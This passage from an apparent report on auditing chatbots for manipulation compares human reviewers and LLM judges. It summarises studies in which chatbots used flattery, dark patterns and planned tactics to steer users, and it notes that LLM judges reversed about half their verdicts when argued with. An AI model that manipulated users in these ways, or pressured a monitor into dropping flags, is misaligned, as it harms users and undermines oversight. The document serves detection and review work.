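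Rerunning a judge is of limited use because it may repeat the same wrong verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick the better of two answers. The judges almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again neutrally, but they reversed 49% of them when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. Claims that experts disagreed were especially effective. The study tested judgments of answer quality, not manipulation, and both models are now old. Even so, a team that argues with its judge about an inconvenient flag may well get the judge to reverse it.

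Some decisions will need human judgement however good the tests become. A test can count how often a chatbot agrees with grieving people, but a person has to judge how much agreement is kind and how much is flattery. Companies also cannot write tests for behaviours that nobody has thought of yet, so a vague report that a model feels "slightly off" deserves investigation even when every score looks good.

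People also have to decide what to do when the tests disagree. In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% of replies acceptable compared with 96.7%. Its trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies. The simulations are deliberately difficult, so they may exaggerate the problem, but ordinary trials may contain too few such conversations to reveal it. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating the discrepancy.

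## What human review catches, what it misses and how to organise it

People notice some kinds of manipulation that software misses, but how much they notice depends on who they are and what they are doing. Expert reviewers judge a system using their knowledge of a subject, as a psychiatrist would when reading a conversation about delusions. Trained annotators need no special background and apply written definitions to large numbers of conversations. Ordinary users are busy with their own tasks, such as planning a trip or settling an argument, and notice manipulation only in passing, if at all.

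### What each group can see

Experts are well placed to notice omissions because they know what a good answer would have contained. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges rated the same 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient, with kappas above 0.93. But the physicians labelled 5% and 11% of the conversations "avoidance", a category the panel never used. The panel counted more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it probably misclassified some evasions. The numbers are small, and the gap between the panel and the first physician could be due to chance.

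Once experts have written down what a good answer includes, software can check for it. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians wrote scenarios about teenagers in difficulty and specified what a safe chatbot should do in each. The team turned these into 22 criteria, refined them over 11 rounds of clinical review, and had an LLM judge apply them to 32,555 simulated conversations. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that they should put safety first cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

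Experts are not always more accurate than software. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), automated safety ratings were at least as reliable as those of an independent clinician. LLM judges in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) caught 77% to 85% of the conversations that clinicians jointly rated as having a high potential for harm. Both results concern mental-health risks, for which clinicians have more settled standards than anyone has for manipulation. Still, the results suggest that experts' time is better spent defining good answers and reading unfamiliar cases than rescoring everything an LLM judge has scored.

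Annotators do well when they have a clear definition of the pattern. For the AI Watchdog experiment described below, two coders read 150 chatbot replies without knowing which ones were scripted to be manipulative. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and in only 2 of the 99 neutral ones. These coders were the study's lead authors, so hired annotators might do worse. They also saw one exchange at a time, so they would have missed a tone that built up over many turns. The evidence that people can detect such a tone is mostly anecdotal, like the unease of the GPT-4o testers.

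Users know what they wanted from a conversation, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from the transcript. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In one pair, the chatbot suddenly asked a personal question. Some participants found this intrusive, but one who imagined chatting for fun welcomed it. A reviewer who didn't know why the person had opened the app could not have said which reaction was more reasonable.

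### Why users are a poor alarm

Users are much less reliable at spotting manipulation in the first place. In Shi and colleagues' study, 34 participants saw a manipulative reply beside a neutral one, and an interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative. Even with this help, only 17 recognised excessive flattery, while 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations.

Participants missed patterns that looked like ordinary chatbot manners or did not interfere with their task. Some trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. One found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping medication, but felt deceived after reading the more cautious reply. Outside a study, users have no such reply to compare. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots openly promoted sponsored books, fewer than a quarter of participants reported any steering.

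### The AI Watchdog experiment

In the experiment where people planned a trip and researched a presentation, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested whether software could help participants notice and resist manipulation. The software, AI Watchdog, is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a classifier detects a dark pattern. The researchers randomly assigned the 150 participants to five groups of 30. The chatbot's script called for a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, and after each one, participants chose whether to follow its recommendation.

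One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two instead received warnings during the chat that named the suspected pattern and prompted them to reconsider. One could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group | Scripted patterns flagged | Recommendations followed |
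|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Eighty percent of participants flagged nothing, and the differences in flagging between groups were not statistically significant. The dismissible warning was the only form of help that significantly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points. The researchers had expected the warning that required a reply to work best, but it showed no clear benefit. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

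Lower compliance is not always an improvement, since a manipulative message can contain a good suggestion. In one of the choices, though, the chatbot praised the worse option, a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Participants could check both facts online. Half of the group with no help (about 15 people) chose that hotel, compared with 13% (about 4 people) of those who saw dismissible warnings. With so few people, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the warnings seem to have improved at least this decision.

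The warnings worked despite an imperfect classifier. The team chose Llama 3.3 70B because it agreed with the script on 92% of the turns used to compare models. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%, and most of the errors were false alarms. On average, people in the dismissible-warning group saw about nine warnings on scripted patterns and four on other messages. Buyers should ask how accurate such a tool was in use as well as in the test used to select it.

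Flagging probably understates what people noticed, because it took an extra click and earned them nothing. But in a questionnaire afterwards, the groups also did not differ significantly in how strongly they thought dark patterns had been present. People who trusted AI more tended to follow more recommendations and report less manipulation. The researchers measured trust only after the task, so the conversation may have partly shaped it. If the pattern holds for real products, the users a chatbot influences most may be among the least likely to complain.

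### The DISARM experiment

In the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues gave people much more detail about the manipulation. The 488 participants each picked a subject on which they had fairly weak views and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the DISARM interface put a tag under each manipulative reply to show whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive behind it. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 used the same chatbot without these features.

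People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for the subject of the conversation, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people without it.

Few of the users confronted the chatbot, even when they could see the labels. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. More often, users argued with its claims or asked for something more specific. A reviewer who searches transcripts for accusations of manipulation will therefore miss many users who have noticed it.

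Before each reply in DISARM, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which no outside auditor would have. Smith and colleagues first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), while an LLM classifier's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve, and current detectors may fall well short of that.

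The design also can't show which part of DISARM worked. The opening notice alone may have produced much of the effect, and some people may have reported a smaller change of mind because they had just learned that the chatbot was manipulative. The hotel choice in the AI Watchdog experiment is less open to this second objection because it was a decision rather than a self-report.

### When reviewers disagree

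Reviewers agree best on narrow questions, such as whether a chatbot gave in to a patient, and less on whether a dialogue is manipulative. The five college students who labelled dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to classify but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, perhaps because the same words can be sincere.

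Reviewers sometimes give the same problem different names. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two student research assistants graded 56 conversations turn by turn, and their agreement on "harmful advice" was low (kappa 0.13). When the researchers examined such disagreements, they often found that both students had marked the same passage, but one had called it reinforcement of a delusion instead. A team can avoid much of this by asking whether anything is wrong before asking which category it belongs to. Yes-or-no questions also help, because reviewers may use a numerical scale in very different ways, as those who scored conversations for Yue and colleagues did.

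Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. Agreement among three clinicians in the SAFE-Teen study was 0.55. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified how chatbots responded when users disagreed with them. Their kappa was 0.54, about the same as the 0.52 between one of them and an LLM judge. An LLM judge that often disagrees with a human reviewer may therefore do no worse than a second human would.

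A team should keep each reviewer's original answer, not just the majority view, because disagreement between reviewers shows which conversations to trust an automated score on least. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every chatbot reply and agreed unanimously on only about a quarter. LLM judges matched the most common human answer less well on the replies that divided people more.

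Better definitions can raise agreement. When Smith and colleagues classified how users had responded to the DISARM chatbot, three of them discussed their disagreements about how to label 30 conversations and revised the definitions. On the next 20 conversations they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. Classifying users' replies may be easier than classifying tactics, but few teams that report low agreement describe this much preparation.

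### Rare cases and tired readers

Reviewers also miss problems because problems are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that expert mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases contained one, but that readers found the same cancers when half the cases did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the same drop in frequency quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, so the effect may differ in size, but a reviewer who has read 200 harmless conversations will probably be less alert when reading the next one.

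*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on whether the searcher was right, helped, though they also increased false alarms. Planting known cases among mammograms did not work better than having two people read each one. A sensible compromise for reviewing conversations is to use two readers and mix suspicious cases with ordinary ones, so that reviewers find something often enough to keep looking.

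Fatigue is also a problem. Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment, which took 30 to 40 minutes, left 18% of the decisions at the end of the two tasks unanswered, possibly because they were tired. Reviewers should work in short sessions and read conversations in a random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same kind of case.

### Culture, leading questions and privacy

Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that praise that seems manipulative in American English may pass for ordinary politeness elsewhere. Their participants and the SAFE-Teen clinicians were all based in the United States, and nobody in Shi and colleagues' study was over 29. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries, which is another reason to recruit reviewers locally and have them read conversations in the original language.

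Carroll and colleagues raised the problem of leading questions when users are asked directly, and it also affects interviews and reviews. Shi and colleagues asked about manipulation in all eleven scenarios and explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, so participants must soon have known what to look for. Their recognition rates are best read as an upper limit. Smith and colleagues used a better question, asking participants what they thought the assistant had been trying to achieve. Including ordinary conversations in the sample shows how often reviewers object to harmless ones.

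Privacy limits what reviewers can read. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Machine-written summaries, like those Anthropic's researchers used, protect users but lose the wording and tone that human reviewers need to judge. Conversations donated with clear consent are a better starting point, and simulated ones can cover subjects that few people would donate conversations about. With real logs, a company should restrict access to a few reviewers, record who reads what, and set a date for deletion. It should remove names and employers but keep the user's circumstances where it safely can, because a user's debts, for example, may be what makes a recommendation exploitative.

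### A review procedure

The steps below are for a company about to release a new version of a chatbot. The SAFE-Teen team checked its LLM judge in much the same way. The clinicians did not know which system they were rating, and they gave their verdicts before seeing each other's or the judge's.

1. Before anyone reads a conversation, write down who can delay or stop the launch and which findings would require a decision from them. The choice should not fall to someone whose targets depend on the launch.
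2. Draw conversations at random, and add separate samples of those that automated checks flagged, those with users who seem vulnerable, and the longest ones. Include some from the current version for comparison.
3. Remove the name and version of the system and the reason for selecting each conversation, then shuffle them all together. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, so ask them afterwards whether they did.
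4. Give each conversation to two reviewers who work independently and have not seen any automated score. At least one should know the subject well.
5. Ask both to read the conversation as the user saw it, and to write in their own words what the assistant seemed to be trying to achieve and what, if anything, bothered them.
6. Only then give them the checklist, together with the operator's instructions and a log of what the assistant did. For every problem, they should quote the words at fault or state what was missing. They should not edit their earlier comments.
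7. Have a third person read the conversations on which the two disagree, and keep all three opinions.
8. Group the written comments. When the same concern keeps coming up, define it, collect examples and build an automated test, then try the test on conversations that nobody used in writing it.

Reviewers write open comments before they see the checklist, because the checklist would steer their attention to the problems it lists. A reviewer who has just answered eight questions about guilt and urgency is less likely to point out that the assistant never mentioned the cheaper option. One person's remark that a reply felt wrong is weak evidence, but ten similar remarks about the new version and none about the old one would justify a closer look before release.

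For a recommender, reviewers should see a whole session of the feed, in order, along with anything the user asked to see more or less of, since a single post will rarely reveal a problem. Outside auditors usually can't stop a launch, but they can settle in advance who will receive their findings and when they will publish them.

### How many conversations to read

Small random samples offer little reassurance about rare problems. Suppose 1 conversation in 500 is manipulative. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is

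$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 0.82$$

or 82%. A team that read 100 conversations and found nothing would have learned very little. For a 95% chance of including at least one manipulative conversation, the sample has to be

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)} \approx 1{,}500$$

One person would need 125 hours to read a sample of 1,500 conversations at five minutes each. That sample size assumes that the reader recognises every manipulative conversation. If readers miss 30% of them, the sample has to grow to about 2,140.

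When the aim is just to find a first example, having one person read more conversations is more efficient than having two people read the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 30% and their errors are independent, together they miss only 9%, and about 1,650 conversations are enough. Reading each of those twice takes 3,300 readings, compared with 2,140 for a single reviewer. Double reading is worthwhile when the team needs to know how reliable its judgements are. A team short of time could double-read everything the first reviewer marked and a random portion of the rest.

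Reading flagged conversations turns up examples much faster. With the detector from the earlier screening example, about 1 flag in 29 would be correct at this rate, so reading 85 flagged conversations would give the same 95% chance of including a real case as reading 1,500 at random. But those 85 can only contain kinds of manipulation that the detector already recognises, and the team still needs the random sample to estimate how common manipulation is. Even if careful readers find nothing in 1,500 random conversations, the true rate could still be just under 1 in 500, which would mean nearly 2,000 manipulative conversations a day on a service with a million daily conversations.
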